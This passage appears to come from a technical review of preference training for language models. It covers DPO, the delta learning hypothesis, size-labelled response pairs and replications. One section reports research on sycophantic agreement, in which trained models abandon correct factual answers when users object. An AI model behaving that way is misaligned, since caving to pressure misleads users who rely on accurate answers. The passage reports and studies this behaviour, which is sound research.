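He and colleagues saw the same split when they built a full recipe one step at a time from 14,000 pairs. Requiring higher-scoring responses raised scores on two benchmarks judged by language models, WildBench (from 25.8 to 29.3) and ArenaHard (from 33.8 to 35.4). The Eurus suite, which covers mathematics, coding and reasoning, rose from 57.5 to 58.0, and LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions, stayed at 25.9.

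Preference training hardly changes a model's factual knowledge. Ivison and colleagues trained their student model on 14 preference datasets, and its factuality score stayed between 54.7 and 55.7. The best dataset, however, raised instruction-following by 8.6 points and truthfulness by 12.7.

A model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate can rise while its performance elsewhere gets worse. Every Open Assistant 2 dataset that Pan and colleagues built raised the win rate but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions. In the most extreme case, which trained the student to prefer low-tier responses over the worst ones, the win rate rose from 12.7 to 15.2 while IFEval dropped from 74.3 to 66.5. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would think this training had helped.

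The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement between the two main studies. AlpacaEval 2 makes up one eighteenth of the average that Ivison and colleagues report, because it is one of three instruction-following benchmarks and instruction-following is one of six categories. A 10.7-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 would therefore raise the average by 0.6 points.

If we apply the same weights to all five gains in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment and assume no change on the other six benchmarks, the overall gain is about 2.3 points. This conversion is rough because the studies score some benchmarks differently. But the result is still nearly three times the 0.8 points that separated the strong, middle and weak groups, so something else must also differ.

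### What else could explain the disagreement

Probably the most important difference is that the 2024 study based its groups on each model's average score over thousands of prompts, while the later study based its tiers on individual responses. A mistaken answer from a strong model can therefore land in the worst tier, and a good one from a weak model in the best. The best tier is also more selective, because it holds the top response out of at least six, whereas the chosen response in the strong group usually had to beat only one other.

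Restricting the pool to one group also narrows the gap in quality between models. The models' mean scores span 1.93 points across all of UltraFeedback but only 0.38 within the strong group, 0.32 within the middle group and 0.87 within the weak group. In the weak group, clearer differences between responses may therefore have compensated for their lower quality.

Pan and colleagues found that the gap between chosen and rejected responses had little effect when the chosen responses stayed the same, which counts against this explanation. But a narrow gap could do more harm when the labels are unreliable. Many of GPT-4's labels are open to dispute, and it presumably made more mistakes when both responses were good. Pairing chosen responses from the strong group with rejected responses from the weak group would have helped separate strength from contrast, but Ivison and colleagues did not do this.

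Another possibility is that a reward model and the AlpacaEval judge both score the same style highly, such as thorough answers with neat formatting. Sorting responses by the reward model's scores would then select for that style, and better AlpacaEval results would partly reflect it.

Pan et al. defend their reward model by reporting that, on 10,000 prompts where it disagreed with a language-model judge, training on the reward model's choices gave better results. But when He et al. compared the same reward model with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, models trained on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average. Neither test rules out the possibility that the reward model and the judge scoring the trained models favor the same kinds of responses. Such an overlap can't fully explain the results, though, because scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU also rose with the quality of the chosen responses,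 and Pan et al. scored both without a judge.

The students and the amount of training differ too. Tülu 2 13B comes from the same generation as many of the models in UltraFeedback's pool, so it may have been able to learn even from the weak group's responses. It was also trained for three passes over 10,000 pairs, whereas Tülu-3-8B-SFT was trained for two passes over about four times as many. Shorter training alone doesn't explain the flat result well, though, since the much smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset still produced a 5.7-point spread in win rate.

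### Replacing the model that writes the chosen responses

Two studies from 2026 varied which models generated the responses and did not use a judge to pick the best one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the chosen ones came from one of six models, ranging from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. All 16,500 training prompts were mathematics problems.

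Using stronger models to write the chosen responses made little difference to the student's mathematics. It steadily improved the student's results in subjects it had not trained on, namely science and engineering questions and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Lee and colleagues suggest the student was already so good at mathematics that it had little left to gain.

This experiment cannot separate the strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses from the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, because the same model wrote all the rejected ones. A judge rated how well each reasoning step followed from the one before, on a scale of 1 to 5. Chosen responses from s1-7B scored 0.96 points higher than the rejected ones, and those from Nemotron-49B scored 2.08 points higher. Most of that increase did not require a model stronger than the student, Nemotron-8B, whose own responses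 scored 2.01 points higher than the rejected ones.

Using a stronger model for the chosen responses can also fail to help. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) regenerated the pairs in a judged dataset of responses from many models, using only two models at a time and always choosing the larger model's response. Training on the original dataset raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the two-model datasets lowered it by a mean of 0.14 points.

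The first experiment paired chosen responses from Qwen3 4B with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. Later experiments used larger models for the chosen responses, including Qwen3 32B, in case the first pair of models was a bad choice. Results across several student models improved slightly but stayed well below those from the judged dataset.

Curci and colleagues suspect that the student learns style cues that reveal which model wrote a response. Length could be one of these cues. The chosen response was the longer one in 81.7% of pairs when Qwen3 4B wrote it and in 81.5% when Qwen3 32B, a model eight times larger, wrote it, compared with 55.3% in the original dataset. But length can't be the only cause, because pairs of OLMo2 models had almost no length difference and still gave poor results.

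### Teacher strength in supervised fine-tuning

SFT depends more directly on the teacher's strength than preference training does, because the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. When Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics, one pass of SFT on responses from s1-7B made Nemotron-8B worse, while SFT on responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 made it better.

The choice of teacher hardly mattered with DPO. Pairing responses from s1-7B with responses from s1-3B helped the student about as much as pairing correct DeepSeek-R1 responses with incorrect ones. The SFT comparison covers only two teachers and one student with 8 billion parameters, so it does not show that the strongest teacher is best for a small student.

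## Can responses from weaker models improve the student?

Nemotron-8B got worse when it imitated s1-7B's responses and better when it learned to prefer them to s1-3B's. Geng and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2025 and concluded more broadly that a student can learn from responses no better than its own, as long as each is paired with a worse one. Their main experiment supports this claim well. Later attempts with other students have gone less well, for reasons that are still unclear.

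### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the claim the delta learning hypothesis, "delta" being their word for the quality gap. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the usefulness of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it makes the student worse or at best does not help.
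2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair takes the student beyond the quality of the chosen response.

This claim is only that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a quality gap will help, so a failed attempt does not refute it. Its practical value depends on how easily a developer can find pairs that work.

One precursor to this idea was *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025), which took the behavior a weak model had learned in alignment training and transferred it to a stronger model, where the effect could grow.

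### UltraFeedback without its strongest models

Geng and colleagues first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100, which excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and WizardLM 70B. They report that the best remaining model was Vicuna 33B, at 1091. Their two students, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had ratings of 1103 and 1176.

They trained each student on the remaining data in two ways, with SFT on the chosen responses and with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

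| Student | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT and DPO differed most on instruction-following. The 8B student's IFEval score fell from 78.2 to 59.9 with SFT and rose to 81.1 with DPO. But its coding score fell slightly with DPO, from 81.6 to 80.4.

Although the responses in this experiment were weak, GPT-4 had scored them, so the labels were not weak. The filter was also imperfect, because it removed WizardLM 70B but kept Bard, even though GPT-4 had given the two models' responses almost the same mean score.

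### Two controlled tests

Geng and colleagues next picked a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. When a prompt asks for bolded sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 of them on average. The researchers had the same model write responses with an exact number of headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the model on several arrangements of these responses, using 16,384 examples for each.

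| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the student to imitate three-heading responses lowered the number of headings it wrote. Training it with DPO to prefer those responses to two-heading ones raised the number to 81, and reversing the preference lowered it. The number barely changed when both responses had three headings, so DPO alone does not produce headings.

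By the measure used, 81 headings is a huge success, but the student put almost every word in bold, which made its answers unreadable. It had learned to use more bold but not when to stop. The ideal-solution formula does not predict 81 headings, because no training response had close to that many and the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is undefined for such responses. The overshoot must come from how the network generalizes.

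The other controlled test concerned general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, always taking the most probable next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. By construction, the student was never trained on a chosen response better than its own.

The student's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of eight benchmarks and a loss of 1.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and a reversed control, which trained the student to prefer the sibling's responses, lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise, but the drop in the reversed control makes that less likely.

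The formula for rejected responses in *Differential Information Distribution* applies to this design. DPO reaches a target model $\pi^*$ if

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The student should differ from the rejected model in the same way as the target differs from the student, up to a scaling by $\beta$. A smaller model from the same family is therefore a good source of rejected responses to the extent that the difference between the 3B model and the 8B student resembles the difference between the student and a better model.

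### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The main test used a realistic training recipe. The Tülu 3 team had built its preference data from about 271,000 prompts, with responses from a pool of models that included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) puts the pool at 22 models. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one.

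Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced everything else. In each dataset, one small model wrote every chosen response, the next-smaller model in its family wrote every rejected response, and no judge compared the responses. They dropped about 6,000 duplicate prompts, which left 264,806 pairs per dataset.

The table shows three such datasets and the original. "Average" covers eleven benchmarks.

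| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

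The best small pair matched the Tülu 3 data even though GPT-4o scored its chosen responses lower, with a mean of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the originals.

The 0.4-point lead means little. Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of pairs, and reported the best of five random seeds for this dataset. The Tülu 3 team also picked the best of several seeds. Without AlpacaEval 2, the two recipes tie at 66.1.

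This main result is also imperfect evidence for the hypothesis, because Qwen 2.5 3B is weaker than the student only in some areas. It scores about twice as high as the student on MATH, so the student's rise from 31.2 to 42.6 on that test could come from ordinary learning from a better teacher.

The weakest pair of models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B, provides the stronger evidence. The 1.5B model scores 11.4 points below the student on average, yet training the student to prefer its responses over the 0.5B model's raised the student's score on nine of the eleven benchmarks. On eight of those nine, the 1.5B model scores below the student's starting point. On GSM8K, for example, it scores 66.2, while the student improved from 76.0 to 79.8. The student's scores fell on the two coding benchmarks, by 2.5 and 1.7 points.

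Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the student's 76.0. SFT on its responses lowered the student's score to 70.3, while training the student to prefer them over Llama 3.2 1B's responses raised the score to 81.5.

Geng and colleagues read some of the Qwen pairs to see what the student might be learning from. In one, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes and gives one each to the 24 pupils in her class, including herself, and to two adults. Qwen 3B correctly answers that four are left, while Qwen 1.5B leaves out the adults and answers six. In others, the larger model gives more detail or explains its reasoning where the smaller one just gives an answer. No single kind of difference appeared in all the pairs.

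The recipe also worked on another student. OLMo-2-7B-SFT rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs and to 54.8 with its own team's judged data. The recipe worked with SimPO too, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. That combination brought Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 62.4. However, the best Qwen pair made the student easier to trick into unsafe answers.

### Size as a substitute for a judge

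When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed 80.5% of the time with the simple rule that the larger model's response is always the chosen one. For comparison, they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time.

Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but lower on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favored longer responses and that the student learned to write them. Its AlpacaEval 2 answers were about 200 characters longer, which the benchmark's length correction penalizes.

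The size rule has no such bias because it doesn't depend on the text. It can still create a length difference if one model writes more than the other. In this dataset, the chosen responses were shorter on average (709 tokens versus 777 for the rejected ones), probably because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.

About one label in five is wrong by GPT-4o's standard, but the student still improves. Each mislabelled pair pushes the student the wrong way, but all the pairs update the same parameters, so their effects add up over many thousands of pairs and the student learns whatever distinguishes the larger model's responses on average. The rule therefore requires both models to come from the same family, where the larger one is usually stronger.

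The size rule removes the need for GPT-4o annotation, which Geng and colleagues estimate costs about $10,000 for the Tülu 3 data. Generating the data takes about 6% of the original computation when a 3B model writes the chosen responses.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a random point in $d$ dimensions, and the correct label is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the boundary defines it. Any other model is a vector $\theta$ with its own boundary, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, falling from 100% at 0° to no better than chance at 90°.

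The cosine of that angle, $\alpha$, is higher for a more accurate model. The student has $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_c$ and the worse teacher $\alpha_r$, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Both teachers may be worse than the student.

For each input, the better teacher's guess $y_c$ is the chosen label and the worse teacher's guess $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss is $-[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)]$, a preference loss with no reference model and no logistic function around the difference. Each training step adds a multiple of $(y_c - y_r)\,x$ to the student's vector. This update is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree.

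**The average direction.** Averaged over all inputs, these steps move the student along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

which is the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive however bad the two teachers are, as long as one is better than the other.

**The condition.** The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and could do harm. The student starts to improve exactly when

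$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}} \;-\; \underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle}_{\text{overlap of errors}} \;>\; 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the corresponding part of $v$. The useful signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student nears perfection. The overlap is large when the teachers' errors line up with errors the student already makes, and training then amplifies those errors.

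Having thousands of dimensions helps because two random directions are then almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in two or three dimensions they often overlap a good deal. The typical overlap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the teachers' errors are random, the errors of most pairs of teachers overlap too little to matter.

Actual training uses small batches, so the student deviates from the average path. The last part of the proof shows that the student stays close to that path if the learning rate is small enough and the batches are large enough, and that it ends up better than it began if training stops at the right time.

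Geng and colleagues give an example with a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. This bound is cautious, since about 95% of random teacher pairs would already help at 100 dimensions. The useful signal is 0.096, while the overlap term is typically about $0.6/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.06 when $d = 100$.

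The theorem explains why the direction can be right, but not why the gains in the Tülu experiment are so large. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the 80% student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy along this path. Training for longer pulls the student toward $v$, which is right only 57% of the time.

Shared errors between the teachers would help, because they cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers in the example erred in exactly the same direction, and that direction was still unrelated to the student's errors, the student could reach about 87%. Two models from one family probably share many errors, which may be a reason to pair them, although the proof does not rely on shared errors.

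### Ending above the chosen responses

Pan and colleagues describe DPO as "fundamentally limited by the quality of the chosen responses", but their formula for the ideal solution does not impose that limit. The accuracies from the proof's example (80%, 70% and 60%) can illustrate this.

If $\beta = 1$ and responses differ only in correctness, training multiplies the student's odds of being correct by the ratio of the chosen responses' odds to the rejected responses' odds. A student that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Chosen responses that are right 70% of the time have odds of 2.33 to 1, and rejected responses that are right 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 to 1. Training therefore multiplies the student's odds by 1.56, raising them to 6.2 to 1, or about 86% correct. Perfectly imitating the chosen responses would have lowered the student's accuracy to 70%.

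The same arithmetic covers the control experiments:

| Chosen responses correct | Rejected responses correct | Student starts at | Student ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

A positive gap between the chosen and rejected responses improves the student, a zero gap has no effect and a reversed gap makes the student worse, as with the bold headings. The ceiling appears only in the bottom row, where the rejected responses are the student's own. A developer can avoid it by taking the rejected responses from a weaker model.

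The quality of the chosen responses still matters. If they were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the student in the top row would reach 96%.

The calculation treats all prompts as alike, but the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the student's 80% means that it always solves four problems in five and never solves the fifth, its odds on the fifth are zero, and multiplying them by 1.56 still gives zero. In this idealized setting, gains come from problems that the student gets right some of the time. A real network might also improve on problems it never solves by applying what it learned from other problems, but the formula does not predict how much.

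The calculation also ignores style cues, and real training stops far short of the ideal solution, so the 86% is not a forecast.

### Replications and failures

In their replication in mathematical reasoning, Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B write several solutions to each of 3,500 problems. They then trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs, which differed in whether the chosen and rejected solutions reached the correct answer. Preferring correct to incorrect solutions raised the student's mathematics average from about 71.1 to 73.0. Puzzlingly, the other three kinds of pairs also raised it, to at least 71.9, even when incorrect solutions were preferred to correct ones.

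Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This fits poorly with the results from the reversed pairs, since reasoning that leads to a wrong answer is presumably worse on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO on mathematical text, regardless of which response is preferred. Training on the same pairs with the preferred response chosen at random would have tested this.

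Developers have used this idea in practice. *Olmo 3* describes a case in which further SFT on reasoning from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, hurt the student, but training it to prefer that reasoning over a much weaker model's helped. Geng and Lambert report that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar setup.

Their account also lists problems the research had not prepared them for. Trained models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Length bias caused trouble, and models that did better on hallucination tests seemed to hallucinate more in ordinary use. In one case, an SFT model that scored below another before DPO scored far above it afterwards, so the best SFT model was not the best starting point for DPO.

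The most serious negative evidence comes from Curci and colleagues, who tested seven students. The table shows how much each student's average score changed after training on the original judged data, and after training on the same prompts with Qwen3 4B's responses chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. The OLMo 2 averages cover four benchmarks, and the others cover seven.

| Student | Judged data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
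|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | −0.71 |

The judged data gave better results every time. Geng and colleagues, however, found a tie for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the larger relative of the student in the top row. On the four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo 2, the 7B student gained about 6.1 points from size-labelled Qwen 2.5 pairs and 7.0 from judged data. The two studies score some of these tests differently, but that can hardly explain why the 7B student gained six points from size-labelled pairs and the smaller one gained half a point.

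The size of the student might matter, and so might the style cues that Curci and colleagues blame. The choice of model pair might also matter, since they did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B.

Training length is another possible explanation. Curci and colleagues ran 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each, while Geng and colleagues ran roughly 3,100 to 8,300 updates of 32 pairs, with learning rates in a similar range. Some of the students in the table may have changed too little during training. But when Curci and colleagues raised the learning rate on size-labelled pairs, performance often dropped sharply, which suggests that more training would not have helped these runs.

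Even where size-labelled pairs work, the student can learn traits other than quality from them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then abandons its answer when the user objects. Larger models tend to do this more often, with Qwen3 32B doing it 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

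The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time before DPO. After training only on pairs with Qwen3 32B's response marked as preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's, it gave in 35% of the time. When the labels were reversed for training, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's rate also more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs that favored Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B.

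The training data contained no example of this behavior. Only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations, and in the 11 cases where a user corrected a fact, both responses reasonably accepted the correction. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two teachers. A developer who labels pairs by model size therefore teaches the student everything that tends to change as models in that family get larger, whether or not it is an improvement.

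## How far apart should the chosen and rejected models be?

Students have improved on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, which are adjacent sizes, and on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, which are near opposite ends of their family's size range. Geng and colleagues did the most systematic study of the range in between, training one student on every possible pairing of seven models. The student needed a clear quality gap, a little over half a point on a five-point scale, and gained almost nothing from a wider one. Training on two of the pairings of strong models made the student worse. Some developers of open models have since adopted very wide gaps, in one case after switching to stronger models brought no improvement.

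### Twenty-one pairings of seven models

The Qwen 2.5 Instruct family has models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs. For each pair, Geng and colleagues generated responses to the Tülu 3 prompts, marked the larger model's response as chosen and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the resulting dataset with DPO. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and each dataset's quality gap is the difference between the two models' mean scores.

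The student's average on eleven benchmarks rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve, although a judge had picked those pairs from a large pool. Their chosen responses average 4.44 and their gap is above 0.55, so their rejected responses must average less than about 3.9. That is slightly below Qwen 2.5 3B's mean of 3.98, even though the Tülu 3 pool had much larger models.

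One dataset raised the student's average by just 2.1 points, less than its gap predicted. It paired the 1.5B model as chosen with the 0.5B model as rejected, the only pairing in which the 1.5B model can be chosen. Geng and colleagues suspect that the 1.5B model was too weak, since it was the only chosen model that scored far below the student. That is plausible, but one dataset isn't enough to establish how strong the chosen model must be.

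The 0.55 figure comes from one judge, one student and one set of prompts, so developers shouldn't treat it as a general threshold. With only seven models to choose from, the widest gaps all require rejecting responses from a very small model, so the curve could mean either that the gap must be wide or that the rejected responses must be poor. A developer choosing a pair from this family would make the same choice under either interpretation.

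Geng and colleagues' proof for logistic regression guarantees an improvement that keeps growing with the gap between the teachers, so it does not predict a plateau, but they acknowledge that language models are more complicated. One possible cause of the plateau is that DPO gives each pair less weight as the student learns to separate the two responses. A student probably learns to separate a 72B model's response from a 0.5B model's quickly, after which the pair adds little to training.

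### How good does the chosen model need to be?

Geng and colleagues also grouped the 21 datasets by chosen model and kept the best result in each group. For comparison, they trained the student with SFT on each Qwen model's responses.

SFT helped only when the model that wrote the responses was stronger than the student, and helped more with each step up in strength. DPO improved the student with every chosen model from 1.5B upward, but once the chosen model was about as good as the student, stronger ones added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model even beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. SFT may have been at a disadvantage because the student had already trained on human-written and GPT-4o responses.

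Keeping only the best result favors the larger models. The 3B model has two possible partners and the 72B model has six, so the 72B model has three times as many chances at a good result. Its best result was still barely higher, which makes the plateau more convincing.

However, the same procedure hides how much the choice of rejected model matters. The 72B group contains both of the datasets that made the student worse. The finding is therefore only that a chosen model much stronger than the student is fine if the rejected model is weak enough. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between chosen and rejected mattered less than the quality of the chosen responses.

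### The two pairings that failed

Training the student to prefer 72B responses over 32B or 14B responses lowered its average score. None of the other 19 datasets did.

During both runs, the student's probability for the chosen responses fell along with its probability for the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and named it likelihood displacement. The DPO loss tracks only the margin between the two responses, as this example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows:

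| | Shift on chosen response | Shift on rejected response | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Student B | −10 | −30 | 20 | 0.13 |

The loss is the same for both students, but training has made student B about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response.

Geng and colleagues conjecture that displacement does the most harm when both responses are much better than the student's own. Making the student less likely to write a rejected response from a 0.5B model does little harm, but a rejected response from a 14B model is better than what the student would normally write. If the chosen response loses probability too, the student becomes less likely to write either good answer, and the probability goes to other responses that may well be worse.

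The paper offers this only as a hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt that it fully explains the failures. Falling probabilities are common in DPO, so seeing them in two failed runs does not show that they caused the failures. A stronger test would be to keep the chosen response's probability from falling and see whether the 72B-over-14B data then helped. Another would be to train a student whose own responses are already as good as the 14B model's. If the hypothesis is right, the same pairs should do less harm to that student.

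The pairing of 32B over 14B also fits the conjecture poorly. It has the same rejected responses as 72B over 14B, and its chosen responses are also far better than the student's. Its gap must be narrower, because the 72B model scored higher than the 32B model. Yet training on it didn't push the student below its starting average. A strong rejected model and a small gap are therefore not enough to guarantee harm. The difference between the two results could be noise, or the 72B model's responses could have some trait that harms the student and that the smaller models' responses lack.

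Label noise could be a simpler explanation than displacement. The size rule mislabeled about a fifth of the 3B and 1.5B pairs by GPT-4o's standard. It is probably wrong more often when both models are strong, because both will answer most prompts well.

Other differences between the models can also affect the student more than a small difference in quality does. Suppose that chosen responses are correct 95% of the time and rejected ones 93% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the ideal student multiplies its odds of being correct by only 1.4. If the chosen model also has a stylistic habit that appears in 60% of its responses and in 40% of the rejected model's, the odds of that habit rise by a factor of 2.25. If the rejected model were instead correct half the time, the odds of being correct would rise by a factor of 19.

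In that calculation the student still becomes slightly more accurate. The logistic-regression proof, in which the useful signal must exceed the overlap of errors, shows how the student could get worse. For a student that is right 80% of the time, replacing teachers at 70% and 60% with teachers at 95% and 93% cuts the useful signal by a factor of about 24. It cuts the typical overlap of errors by a factor of only about 5, because even good teachers make some mistakes. Better teachers can therefore be riskier if their accuracies are too close.

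### A wide gap for Olmo 3's reasoning model

Olmo 3 used one of the widest gaps available to train its reasoning model, pairing chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. It filtered the chosen responses for irrelevant topics and mentions of other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected ones, because a bad response might still provide a useful contrast.

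In *Olmo 3*, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the student's average score, while DPO raised it. The student was a development version of the 7B model, and the average covers ten benchmarks, including the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
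| Student before training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Student after SFT on chosen | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the student's score on all ten benchmarks, even though Qwen3 32B outscored the student on each one. In the Qwen 2.5 experiments, SFT on a stronger model's responses had always helped.

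The Olmo 3 team suggests that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the student had already seen. The student's earlier training had used reasoning from the strong reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the team had checked many of those responses against tests or instructions. The team did not check the chosen responses in the preference data for correctness. A strong model's unfiltered responses can be worse training material than filtered responses from a similar model, and that may have happened here.

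DPO on the same responses raised scores by 2.6 points on average, mostly in mathematics and coding, but lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points. The comparison shows that the rejected responses matter a great deal, but not that the gap had to be this wide, because the experiment did not include a closer rejected model such as Qwen3 8B.

The gains also lasted through the next stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In single runs of 1,000 steps, the 7B student reached an average of 71.9 when this stage followed SFT directly and 74.1 when DPO came between them. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it did more than make the student more consistent on problems it could already solve fairly often.

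Hugging Face had chosen the same two models a few months earlier. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3B model that can answer with or without a reasoning stage. For the reasoning mode, the developers marked Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. For the non-reasoning mode, they used the Tülu 3 preference data.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that was more stable and gave better results in its internal tests. Scores rose in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas. Hugging Face does not compare different gaps, so these results show that a wide gap between the chosen and rejected models can work, but not that it works better than a narrower one.

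### When every model in the pool is strong

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, the team first tried to update the judged data from its previous model, OLMo 2. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and added newer models to the pool. The new data was no better than the old data.

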